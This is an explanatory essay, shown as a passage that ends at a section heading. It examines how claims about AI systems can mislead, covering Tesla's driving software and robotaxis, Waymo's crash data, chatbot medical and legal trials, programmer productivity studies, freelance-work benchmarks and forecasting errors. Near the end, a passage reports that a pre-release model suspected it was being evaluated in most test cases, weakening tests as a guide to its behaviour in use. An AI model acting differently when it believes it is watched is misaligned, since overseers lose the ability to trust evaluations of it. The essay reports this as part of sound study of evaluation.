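The Swedish screening trial used a control group to measure what the AI added. The carmaker Tesla has rarely offered such a fair comparison for its driving software. In October 2016, it published a video of a Model X travelling along ordinary roads. According to the caption, the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons" and the car was driving itself. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, promoted the video on Twitter with the message "Tesla drives itself (no human input at all)", according to This Is Tucson.

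### How Tesla made the 2016 video

Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's director of Autopilot software, described the filming under oath in July 2022, in a lawsuit brought by the family of Walter Huang, an Apple engineer who died when his Tesla crashed in 2018. Claims Journal's *Tesla Video Promoting Self-Driving Was Staged, Engineer Testifies* (2023) carries the Reuters report of the testimony. The car in the video followed a route that Tesla had mapped beforehand, and drivers took control during test runs. The car hit a fence during one attempt to show it parking itself. The video also showed the car stopping at red lights and moving off at green ones, which the system Tesla was selling could not do.

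Elluswamy said the video was meant to show what Tesla could build, not what customers could buy in 2016. The Drive reports that Musk had told staff much the same, but that the caption described the car's abilities in the present tense. Carmakers often show prototypes, and Tesla could have avoided most of the criticism by calling this one a prototype.

The film shows that a car with a detailed map of one route could produce enough good footage for a film, but not how often the car succeeded. If a car completes a route without help one time in five, a crew that films ten attempts has an 89% chance of getting at least one clean run. If Tesla's drivers intervened only in runs the company discarded, the caption may have been literally true of the final take. A customer would still have needed to know how often drivers had to intervene and how the car performed on roads Tesla had not mapped.

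### What the driver has to do

Engineers grade driving automation on a scale from SAE International, a standards body. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), explains the two levels relevant here. In a Level 2 system, the software steers, brakes and accelerates, but a person must watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. A Level 4 car does all the driving without supervision, but only under certain conditions, such as within one city.

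Tesla's Autopilot, which kept a car in its lane and at a distance from the car in front, was a Level 2 system. Full Self-Driving (FSD), which also handles junctions and city streets, is still Level 2 in customers' cars.

A low crash rate under supervision is weak evidence that a car can drive alone. Suppose that a Level 2 system would crash every 1,000 miles without a driver, and that drivers prevent 999 out of 1,000 of those crashes. The supervised cars would crash once every million miles, which is a good record.

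Supervision also gets harder as the software improves, because a driver who has had nothing to correct for weeks tends to stop watching. IIHS warns that the monotony of supervising makes drivers' attention fade and that many of them trust such systems too much.

A system's name can add to that trust. In a 2019 IIHS survey, 48% of drivers thought it would be safe to take their hands off the wheel while using a system called "Autopilot". The figure was 33% or less for the names that four other carmakers used. Airline pilots know that an autopilot needs watching, but most car buyers have no experience of flying. The name "Full Self-Driving" implies that the driver has even less to do.

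### Crashes, attention and the 2023 recall

In April 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed an almost three-year investigation of crashes in which Tesla's Autopilot had been on. In 211 of the 467 crashes it classified, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or at least brake for. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse had apparently played a part. It blamed a gap between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what the system could do, and said Tesla's methods of keeping drivers attentive were too weak.

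In December 2023, while NHTSA's investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about two million cars, nearly all those it had sold in the United States. A software update added more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. Tesla did not accept the agency's analysis but carried out the recall. NHTSA then opened a second investigation into whether the update was adequate, because some cars that had received it had crashed.

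Huang's crash illustrates the problem of driver inattention. Fortune (2023) reported that federal investigators found the car had not detected Huang's hands on the wheel at impact, and that phone data suggested a game might have been running. But NHTSA's investigation did not compare crash rates with and without Autopilot, so it could not establish whether using Autopilot made crashes more likely.

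### The Florida verdict

On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend.

In August 2025, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* put about a third of the blame on Tesla and the rest on McGee, and ordered Tesla to pay $243 million. According to Gadget Review's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243M Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash Case*, $42.6 million of this was compensation and $200 million was punitive damages, and Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial.

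Tesla argued that a reckless driver had caused the crash, that the car had no defect and that the verdict "defies common sense". McGee had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's speed control. Tesla asked the court to cut the punitive damages to about $23 million under a Florida cap. Judge Beth Bloom refused in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supports" the verdict.

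Tesla appealed. In July the US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups filed a brief supporting the company, as did the conservative Washington Legal Foundation. The foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that punishing Tesla makes no sense when the jury held the driver primarily responsible. The Chamber still listed the appeal as pending in the summer of 2026 (U.S. Chamber of Commerce, 2026).

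McGee's negligence doesn't settle whether Tesla was also responsible, since Level 2 systems are built for human drivers, whose attention wanders. But the case concerned one crash in a 2019 car, so the jury's verdict is not evidence of how safe the system was in general.

### California's case against the names

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of false advertising. It objected to the names of Tesla's driver-assistance features and to a sentence on the company's website about trips with "no action required by the person in the driver’s seat". Tesla first argued that the DMV had known about the names for years without objecting, and that the case violated its right to free speech, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023).

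An administrative judge ruled against Tesla after a five-day hearing in July 2025, finding that the company's naming followed "a long but unlawful tradition" of using ambiguity to mislead consumers (quoted in Electrek, 2026). The California DMV adopted the ruling that December (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The judge had proposed suspending Tesla's licences to make and sell cars for 30 days, but the DMV instead gave the company 60 days to stop using the word "Autopilot".

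Tesla complied, and California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirmed that Tesla would keep its licences. The company had already renamed the other product "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". Carscoops (2026) reports that Tesla went further than the DMV required and discontinued Autopilot in the United States and Canada.

Evolv, the scanner maker, settled with the Federal Trade Commission without admitting anything, but Tesla has a formal finding against it. In a lawsuit dated 13 February 2026, Tesla seeks to reverse that finding, saying the California DMV "wrongfully and baselessly" labelled it a false advertiser. Electrek's *Tesla sues California DMV to reverse ‘Full Self-Driving’ false advertising ruling* reports Tesla's argument that the DMV never proved consumers had been misled. The 2019 survey is some evidence that the name "Autopilot" misled people,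 though respondents judged the name alone and had not read Tesla's instructions to stay alert.

Tesla has done better in a lawsuit brought by California buyers over its statement that cars sold since October 2016 had all the hardware they needed for full self-driving. According to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026), an appeals court ruled in October 2026 that the buyers could not sue as a group, because each might have seen different advertising. The court did not decide whether Tesla's statement was true, and the case continues.

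### How a system can look safer than it is

Tesla now argues for FSD mainly with statistics. Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet* reports Tesla's November 2025 figures for roads other than motorways, which show one major collision every 2.9 million miles with FSD and one every 505,000 miles for the average American driver. A year later, Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions than human drivers, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of the company.

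Suppose a system has no effect on safety. Average drivers in average cars have 1 crash per million miles on motorways and 3 on other roads. They do 30% of their driving on motorways, so overall they have 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 crashes per million miles. Owners of the system use it mostly on motorways. Their cars are also newer and crash 30% less often whoever is driving. The company counts only the half of crashes that set off an airbag, while the average driver's figure includes all crashes.

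| Differences between the two groups | Crashes per million miles with the system | How much safer it looks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | No safer |
| 80% of miles on motorways | 1.4 | 1.7 times |
| Newer cars as well | 0.98 | 2.4 times |
| Only airbag crashes counted as well | 0.49 | 4.9 times |

The useless system now looks almost five times safer than the average driver.

Tesla has dealt with part of the first problem by reporting motorways separately, but the other two remain in its comparison with the average driver. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, notes that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety features that every new car has. Tesla says its "U.S. average" comes from government estimates of crashes in which at least one vehicle was towed, while its own figures count crashes in which an airbag or similar device went off. A car can need towing without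 its airbags opening.

The age of the cars seems to matter a great deal. According to Koopman's account of the 2025 figures for motorways, FSD went 8.9 million miles between major collisions, 5.9 times as far as the average driver's 1.5 million. But people driving Teslas themselves, with features such as automatic braking, went 5 million miles, so FSD went only 1.8 times as far as they did.

Tesla agrees that this is the better test, calling it "the most direct and statistically valid comparison". Tesla's *Article 39*, a document supporting its requests for regulatory exemptions, reports 40–69% fewer major collisions with FSD than in manually driven Teslas with the same kind of safety features, depending on the type of road. These are the company's most useful figures because they compare the same cars and use the same definition of a crash.

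The driving conditions may still differ, because drivers choose when to turn FSD on. Koopman also cites reports that FSD switches itself off in sun glare, which is dangerous for people too. Tesla counts a crash against FSD only if the system was active in the five seconds before it, while NHTSA's reporting rule uses a 30-second window. The most violent crashes can also destroy the equipment that reports them. Koopman concludes that FSD could be safer or more dangerous than driving without it.

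Critics' figures need the same care. In *Tesla's record month*, Lambert (2026) counted 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver assistance in July 2026, four of them fatal, but calculating a crash rate also requires the miles driven. Motorhead argues that crashes have risen faster than miles, and notes that the share of FSD driving done off motorways grew from 36% to 42% in a year. At the crash rates in the example above, that shift would raise the overall rate by about 7% even if the software had not changed.

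Outsiders can't easily check how well Tesla's driver assistance performs, because Tesla redacts much of what it reports. In *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, Hill and Parkinson (2026) identified three more fatal crashes in federal records and questioned how much the public can learn from those records.

### Waymo's crash data

Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, runs Level 4 taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. It publishes their mileage, so other researchers can calculate a crash rate. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) did this in *Rise of the machines* for IIHS, which insurers fund.

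Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts, such as a car scraping its underside on a driveway, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. So the researchers read the description of each robotaxi crash from July 2021 to December 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have told the police. After they removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and events that were not really crashes, 736 crashes across all companies remained. They judged 22% of these reportable, including 64 that involved driverless Waymos.

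Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles without a driver. Human drivers in the same four urban areas and the same years had 4.06, excluding motorways, which driverless Waymos did not use. Waymo's rate was 68% lower. Allowing only for chance variation in the number of crashes, the true reduction is probably between 60% and 76%.

Judging which crashes people would report was subjective, but the result doesn't depend much on those judgements. Waymo would have matched the human rate only with about 200 reportable crashes, three times as many as the researchers counted. The human drivers had older cars on average, which favours Waymo. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where there were few miles.

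Waymo's own figures are similar. *Autonomous driving safety*, a post on an investors' forum, cites Waymo's estimate of 82% fewer injury crashes per mile over 220 million miles to March 2026, while IIHS found 81% fewer on the older data. The two figures are not fully independent, since both rely on Waymo's mileage and crash reports. In September 2026 Waymo raised its claim to 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026).

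Deaths are too rare to learn much about them from the IIHS data. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, so average drivers would have had about an even chance of covering 50 million miles without a death, as Waymo's cars did.

### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its own taxi service in Austin in 2025 with safety monitors in the cars, and started removing them on 22 January 2026. In July, Compton (2026) reported that Elluswamy had told investors Tesla's robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents". Tesla decides what counts as "notable". Motorhead's tally of the company's reports to NHTSA shows about three driverless crashes a month from May to July.

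Even 380,000 miles without an incident would prove little, because by the same arithmetic as for a test without failures, that record is consistent with one incident every 127,000 miles. EVXL's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Crash Every 57,000 Miles* (2026) quotes Tesla's own estimate that typical drivers have one minor collision every 229,000 miles.

By the end of September, according to Motorhead, the driverless cars had covered nearly 2 million miles and had 24 crashes, one of which put somebody in hospital. That is about 12 crashes per million miles, but this rate can't be compared with Waymo's 1.28 because nobody has sorted Tesla's crashes by the IIHS method. The human drivers in the IIHS study had 4.06 reportable crashes per million miles, or about eight in 2 million. If more than eight of Tesla's 24 crashes were serious enough to report, its robotaxis did worse than those drivers, and if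 only three were, they did about as well as Waymo's.

| Result | Who produced it | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| FSD: nine times fewer major collisions | Tesla | Human drivers in general |
| FSD: 40–69% fewer major collisions | Tesla | People driving similar Teslas |
| Waymo: 82% fewer injury crashes | Waymo | Human drivers in similar conditions |
| Waymo: 68% fewer reportable crashes | IIHS, using Waymo's mileage | Human drivers in the same cities and years |
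| Tesla robotaxis: 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles | Motorhead, from Tesla's reports to NHTSA | None |

People have also driven some of Tesla's robotaxis remotely. Motorhead found five crashes since 2025 in which a remote operator was steering, usually because the car had stopped or could not proceed. Tesla nevertheless reported its automated system as engaged in all five. Motorhead found no such case in more than 2,700 reports from Waymo and its competitor Zoox.

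Tesla's Cybercab robotaxi was in eight crashes in the two months after its launch, according to *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026). Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi* reports that four happened in driverless service at about 8 km/h or less, and that the two that caused injuries happened at higher speeds in trials with a test driver. In October 2026, NHTSA began evaluating a petition that alleges, based on three videos, that Tesla's robotaxis speed in school zones. NHTSA (2026) lists no crashes connected with the petition.

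Tesla now promises that customers' own cars will drive unsupervised in 2027. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call*, reports that the company made the promise in October but skipped a question about upgrades for cars with an older onboard computer. Tesla had told buyers of many of those cars that the hardware was already sufficient.

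## Language models: test scores against patients, programmers and paid work

A language model is a program that learned to write by training on huge amounts of text. Its results depend partly on the person using it, just as a supervised Tesla's crash record depends partly on its driver. Most benchmarks leave out the user and give the model a complete, well-worded question. Researchers have also tested models with members of the public trying to understand symptoms, with programmers at work, and on real freelance jobs. The results vary widely. Chatbots did not help people in a large medical trial, while the best model's success rate on the freelance jobs rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in about a year.

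### Chatbots and patients

In February 2026 Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford published a randomised trial of chatbots in *Nature Medicine*. Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods for patients* (2026) describes the ten scenarios the researchers wrote with doctors, which ranged from a common cold to a life-threatening brain bleed. The researchers first gave these directly to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+. They then asked 1,298 people in Britain to work out what was wrong in a scenario and what to do about it, such as calling an ambulance or seeing a doctor. Some chatted with one of the models. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine.

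| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |
| Control group | Over 40% | About the same as people using a model |

Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* gives the control group's figure for conditions and reports that the group's lead over the chatbot users was statistically significant.

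Diagnostic accuracy fell by about 60 percentage points once people were involved, and most of the coverage focused on this drop. The column for actions matters more to a patient, who needs to know whether to go to hospital before knowing the name of the illness. Even when given the whole scenario, the models chose the right action only 56.3% of the time, so people who told the model everything and followed its advice exactly would still have been wrong in more than four cases out of ten. A benchmark that tested only diagnosis would not have revealed this error rate.

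Information got lost in both directions. The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely and found that people often left out important facts or got them wrong. The Star's *Health advice from AI Chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows* (2026) describes a participant who mentioned severe stomach pains lasting an hour, but not where they were or how often they came. The model's suggestion was indigestion, but the correct answer was gallstones. Two other participants described the same scenario, bleeding on the brain. One wrote that the worst headache ever had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o's advice was to go to the emergency room. The other wrote of a "terrible headache", and the advice was to rest in a dark, quiet room.

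The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) reports that the models' replies often mixed good and bad information, which users struggled to tell apart. Some users ignored a correct diagnosis.

Moderate losses at each step can produce a result like this. Suppose people give the model enough information 70% of the time, it then names the right condition 95% of the time, and people accept that answer half the time. They will end up with the right condition in 0.7 × 0.95 × 0.5, or about 33%, of cases.

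About half of the mistakes seemed to come from the users. Bean does not think users should have to write the perfect question, because doctors don't expect that of patients and ask them questions instead. Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, cite a 1975 study of 80 new patients at a clinic. For 66 of them, the diagnosis the doctor made after reading the referral letter and questioning the patient matched the one finally accepted.

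The trial has two limits. Its participants were acting out somebody else's illness, and people in real pain might describe it better, or worse if they are frightened. The models also dated from late 2024. OpenAI told The New York Times, in an article carried by The Star, that it had since retired the version in the trial, and that its current models make far fewer errors in urgent situations and are about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question.

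Tests of newer models only partly support OpenAI's reply. In July 2026, Hua and colleagues tested three models, chosen to resemble what users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude would get, with scripted patients instead of real ones. Each of the four scripts opened with a vague message and revealed the danger later. In one, a patient who suspects food poisoning turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped an insulin injection, which can be fatal.

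In 9 of the 12 combinations of script and model, the first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered any questions. None of the three models asked the vomiting patient about long-term illness or medication. With a short added instruction to ask questions first, no first reply gave home-care advice before the patient had answered a question, but still only one model asked the vomiting patient about illness or medicines. The models did better when danger was obvious. All three responded to "chest hurt" with emergency warnings and questions, and without any added instruction they corrected a patient's openly risky plan, such as drinking alcohol and going to sleep, in 8 of 9 cases. Four scripts are too few to estimate how often this happens to patients, but they suggest that a model can ask more questions and still fail to ask the right one in time.

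OpenAI also has a product meant for this job. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examined ChatGPT Health, which the company launched in January 2026 to advise people on how urgently they need care. According to Hua and colleagues' summary, it under-rated more than half of the emergencies, recommending an appointment within 24 to 48 hours instead of the emergency department. In borderline cases, adding that family or friends had played down the symptoms multiplied the odds of a different recommendation by about 12, mostly towards less urgent care. (The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.7 to 36.6, so the size of this effect is very uncertain.)

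A test can also make a medical model look worse than it is. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models on the same cases in a rigid format and a more natural one. They averaged 63.6% in the rigid format and 70.1% in the more natural one. A sixth model, GPT-5.3 Instant, went from 72.9% to 81.5%. One of the rigid prompts required a single letter from A to D, even from a model that would normally have asked a question first, and a doctor would probably also do worse under that rule.

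None of these tests compared members of the public using newer models with a control group, as the Oxford trial did with older ones. Researchers have started testing newer systems in clinics, for example in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026), but a feasibility study is a first step and usually has no control group. Adam Mahdi, the Oxford trial's senior author, plans similar studies in other countries and languages. OpenAI may well be right that its current models would do better, and it could test this fairly cheaply because the scenarios and method already exist.

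### Legal research tools

Lawyers are better able than patients to check a model's answer, if they take the time. After several lawyers had filed court documents citing cases that ChatGPT had invented, the legal publisher LexisNexis advertised a research tool with "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". Such tools search a database of real cases, then have a language model write an answer from the results. This makes the model less likely to invent a case, but it can still misread a real one.

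In *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford tested the claim with more than 200 legal questions. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it was false or if it cited a source that did not support it. The tools from LexisNexis and its rival Thomson Reuters hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their answers. OpenAI's GPT-4 did worse without a legal database, so the database search helped.

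The advertisement may have been accurate if it meant only that every link led to a real case, but a lawyer could easily have taken it to mean that the case supported the tool's answer. Thomson Reuters replied that its own testing, on the kinds of questions customers ask, showed about 90% accuracy. The Stanford questions were deliberately harder than average, and some contained a false premise.

These results are now out of date. In October 2025 the testing company Vals AI compared ChatGPT and three specialised legal products with practising lawyers on about 200 research questions, and all four scored higher overall than the lawyers. The test did not include the LexisNexis or Thomson Reuters tools, so it does not show how much they have improved.

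### Programmers with and without AI

Programmers are among the heaviest users of language models, and their work leaves detailed records. They also make large claims about the tools. MIT Sloan reports hearing that developers can do "in a matter of minutes what used to take an entire day".

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, ran the best-known trial. It involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers randomly chose whether the developer could use AI on each of 246 tasks. The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, but tasks took 19% longer when they could use it. Afterwards, they still estimated that AI had cut their time by 20%.

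The slowdown result is dated because it was measured with tools from the first half of 2025. The study also covered only a small group of developers, working on mature projects they already knew well, and the 95% confidence interval ran from a 2% to a 39% increase in completion time. The gap between the developers' own estimates and their measured times remains more useful, because it is a reason to distrust any estimate based on asking people how much time they saved.

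METR began a larger experiment in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported in February that AI cut the time per task by 18% for the ten developers who returned from the first trial and by 4% for the 47 new ones. Neither figure is statistically distinguishable from no effect, and METR thinks both are unreliable and probably too low.

The study ran into trouble because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, especially as METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20.

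Suppose a developer has 100 tasks of equal length, and AI saves 5% of the time on 70 of them and 60% on the other 30. The average saving is 21.5%. If the developer submits only the 70 tasks with the 5% saving, even a perfectly run experiment would measure a saving of only 5%. Some developers also let several AI agents work at once, which made it hard to tell how long each task took.

METR (2026) also ran a survey in May 2026, in which respondents typically said that AI had made them three times as fast and had raised the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times. METR's own staff gave lower figures than any other group, possibly because they remembered the 2025 trial.

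### More code, somewhat more software

Developers can write code faster without finishing more software. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared what the two did next.

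| Measure of output | With all three generations of AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times as many |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%. Developers chose when to adopt the AI tools, and they may have been more likely to do so when about to start a busy project. Demirer and colleagues checked for this by applying the same method to coding tools without AI, and found no sign that adopters were already pulling ahead before adoption.

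Their explanation is that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human work that follows. This number describes how easily more of one can make up for less of the other, and 0.25 is low. In a simplified version with one stage and equal weights, let A be the amount of AI-assisted code and H the amount of human work on it, both starting at 1. Output is

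Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponent −3 comes from (0.25 − 1) / 0.25. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and no further increase in A can raise it above that. The Air Force's AI-written attack plans ran into the same limit when experts had to check each one.

Few people use the extra software yet. In four large app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose from mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not grow. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people need time to discover them, and the data don't show which. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit could be.

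*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analyses 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a mid-sized company that sells customer-support software to other businesses. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told the engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, and chose the number of merged pull requests as the measure. By that measure, output doubled. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month before the order and 44.3 in April 2026.

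A target like that gives people a reason to split their work into smaller pieces. They apparently didn't, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. He and colleagues compared developers before and after they began using AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone in the same month, and found a gain of about 1.5 times. The rest of the increase happened across the whole company at once in early 2026. Better models or other changes in those months may have caused it.

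The gain was also very uneven. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and the lightest gained nothing, though productive people may simply use AI more. Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories started since 2022 but by a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. This may partly explain why the developers METR studied, who worked on mature projects, got so little from AI in 2025.

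The share of changes that developers later reverted, or undid, did not rise. But somebody has to notice a fault before reverting a change, and people were reviewing less. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human fell from 39% to 21%. Automatic reviewers covered 84% by the end, up from about 19%. According to He and colleagues, the flat revert rate is evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but it could miss defects or code that is hard to maintain.

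They also regard their company as close to a best case, because it did not limit spending on AI tools. Its bill for one tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month.

### Freelance projects from start to finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures whether an AI agent can do a whole job alone, whereas the programming studies measured people working with AI. It uses 240 projects, mostly collected from freelancers on the website Upwork, in fields such as architecture, game development, product design and data analysis. Each project includes the written brief, the files the freelancer started from and the finished work. The median project had taken a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, but some had taken more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000.

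The agent receives the brief and the files. Trained human judges then compare its work with the freelancer's and choose one of three verdicts: a reasonable client would reject it, a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good as the freelancer's, or it is better overall. The automation rate is the share of projects that get either of the last two verdicts. The judges do not use a checklist, because early attempts showed that work could meet every item on one and still look unprofessional. They agree with one another more than 94% of the time. A separate score compares pairs of AI systems directly, so it can show progress even when a client would reject the work of both.

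When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent had an automation rate of 2.5%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) gives 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. On the 230 projects that the index keeps private for testing, a rate of 41.3% would mean 95 accepted jobs. If those projects are treated as a random sample of similar work, the margin of error is about 6 percentage points either way, so the increase since 2025 is far too large to be due to chance.

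The automation rate counts every project equally, so it does not show what share of the money AI could earn. If three projects cost $100, $200 and $700, and an agent can complete only the first, for $5, its automation rate is 33%, but using it would reduce the total bill from $1,000 to $905, a saving of 9.5%. The index reports this saving separately as "autoflation". The average project in the index cost about $633, three times the median, so a few expensive projects account for much of the value, and the difference between the two measures could be large in practice.

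The index also excludes freelance work that requires talking to the client, physical work such as local photography, and work whose results take months to judge. On the other hand, it gives no credit for a job that is nearly finished. A drawing with one wrong dimension counts as a failure, although an architect could correct it in five minutes and still save a day of work.

A client who used Claude Fable 5.2 would have no freelancer's version to compare its work with. About 59% of the jobs would fall short, and the client would have to work out which. One viewing might be enough to judge an animation, but finding an error in one formula of a financial model could take nearly as long as doing the job, and the client might then do better to hire a person.

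### Leaked questions and chosen scores

Some high scores reflect memory, because language models learn from text collected across the internet. If that text includes a benchmark's questions and answers, a model can repeat an answer without being able to work it out. If a model can solve 60% of a benchmark's questions and has memorised a random 20% of the answers, it will score 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 60%, or 68%. This can happen without cheating, for example after a student posts the questions on a forum.

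The Remote Labor Index publishes only ten of its projects to guard against leaks. None of the descriptions can be found by searching the web, and the test blocks sites where some of the finished work exists online. But outsiders cannot check the private projects for errors or judge whether they resemble their own work.

Selective reporting can make a model look better than its rivals even when no test questions have leaked into its training data. If two equally good models are tested on 20 benchmarks and chance decides each winner, each model will win about ten. Each developer can then publish a table of eight benchmarks that its own model won, and every number in both tables will be correct.

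The number of attempts also matters, as it did in Tesla's 2016 video. A model that solves a problem 40% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in five independent attempts. The higher figure is fair for a mathematical proof, since a computer can check all five attempts and keep one that works. It would badly mislead a patient, who gets one answer and can't check it. A score may also depend on how much computation the developer paid for. Anthropic obtained the 41.3% at a high-effort setting, so a customer who chooses a cheaper setting should expect a lower score.

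Test tasks can also differ from the job itself. The writer of a medical exam question has already done part of a doctor's work by deciding which symptoms are relevant. Hua and colleagues argue that a developer who cites exam scores in support of a medical chatbot is making an untested claim about the earlier stage, when someone has to learn those symptoms from the patient. Hospital prediction software had a similar problem when developers scored it partly on data from after doctors had begun to suspect sepsis.

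Models increasingly suspect that they are being tested, so their behaviour in tests is a weaker guide to their behaviour in use. The UK AI Security Institute reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that, in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation.

### Forecasts that were too low

Forecasts made over the same period as the Oxford trial and METR's first experiment mostly underestimated AI progress, although those two studies alone might suggest that claims about AI are generally inflated. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also expected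 too little. Company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, and Todd estimates that what they promised within six months typically took between six and 18 months.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
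| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI researchers (median): AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics around 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most forecasters about both tests. The last row comes from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 published AI researchers, which gave the Millennium Prize problems as an example of what that row describes.

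Mathematics is an important case in which high test scores carried over to work outside the test. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of open problems, although Todd had expected a gap between solving difficult problems with known answers, like those in FrontierMath, and finding something new. Models that had merely memorised FrontierMath would have stalled on open problems, which have no answers to memorise.

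Part of the error came from misreading small numbers. Todd had not fully appreciated that, on the curve these scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. On the Remote Labor Index, the score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months, which is about four doublings. The first doubling brought it only to 5%, so someone who saw that score might have thought that almost nothing had happened.

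Most of the forecasts in Todd's list concern benchmarks, which are easy to score and which developers work hard to improve. Predictions about everyday use were more accurate. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. They also expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now, and Todd agrees there hasn't been one. Benchmark scores can rise without a large economic effect if, as Demirer and colleagues found in software, much of what AI produces still has to wait for a person.

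## Independent testing at the Pentagon and what better tests would measure

Oxford researchers could test chatbots on the public because anyone can use one, but hardly anyone outside the Pentagon can test a missile or a targeting program. Soldiers, Congress and voters therefore depend on the Pentagon's own testers. The most independent of them work for the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an office Congress created in 1983. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to cut about three quarters of its civilian posts.

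### What the test office does

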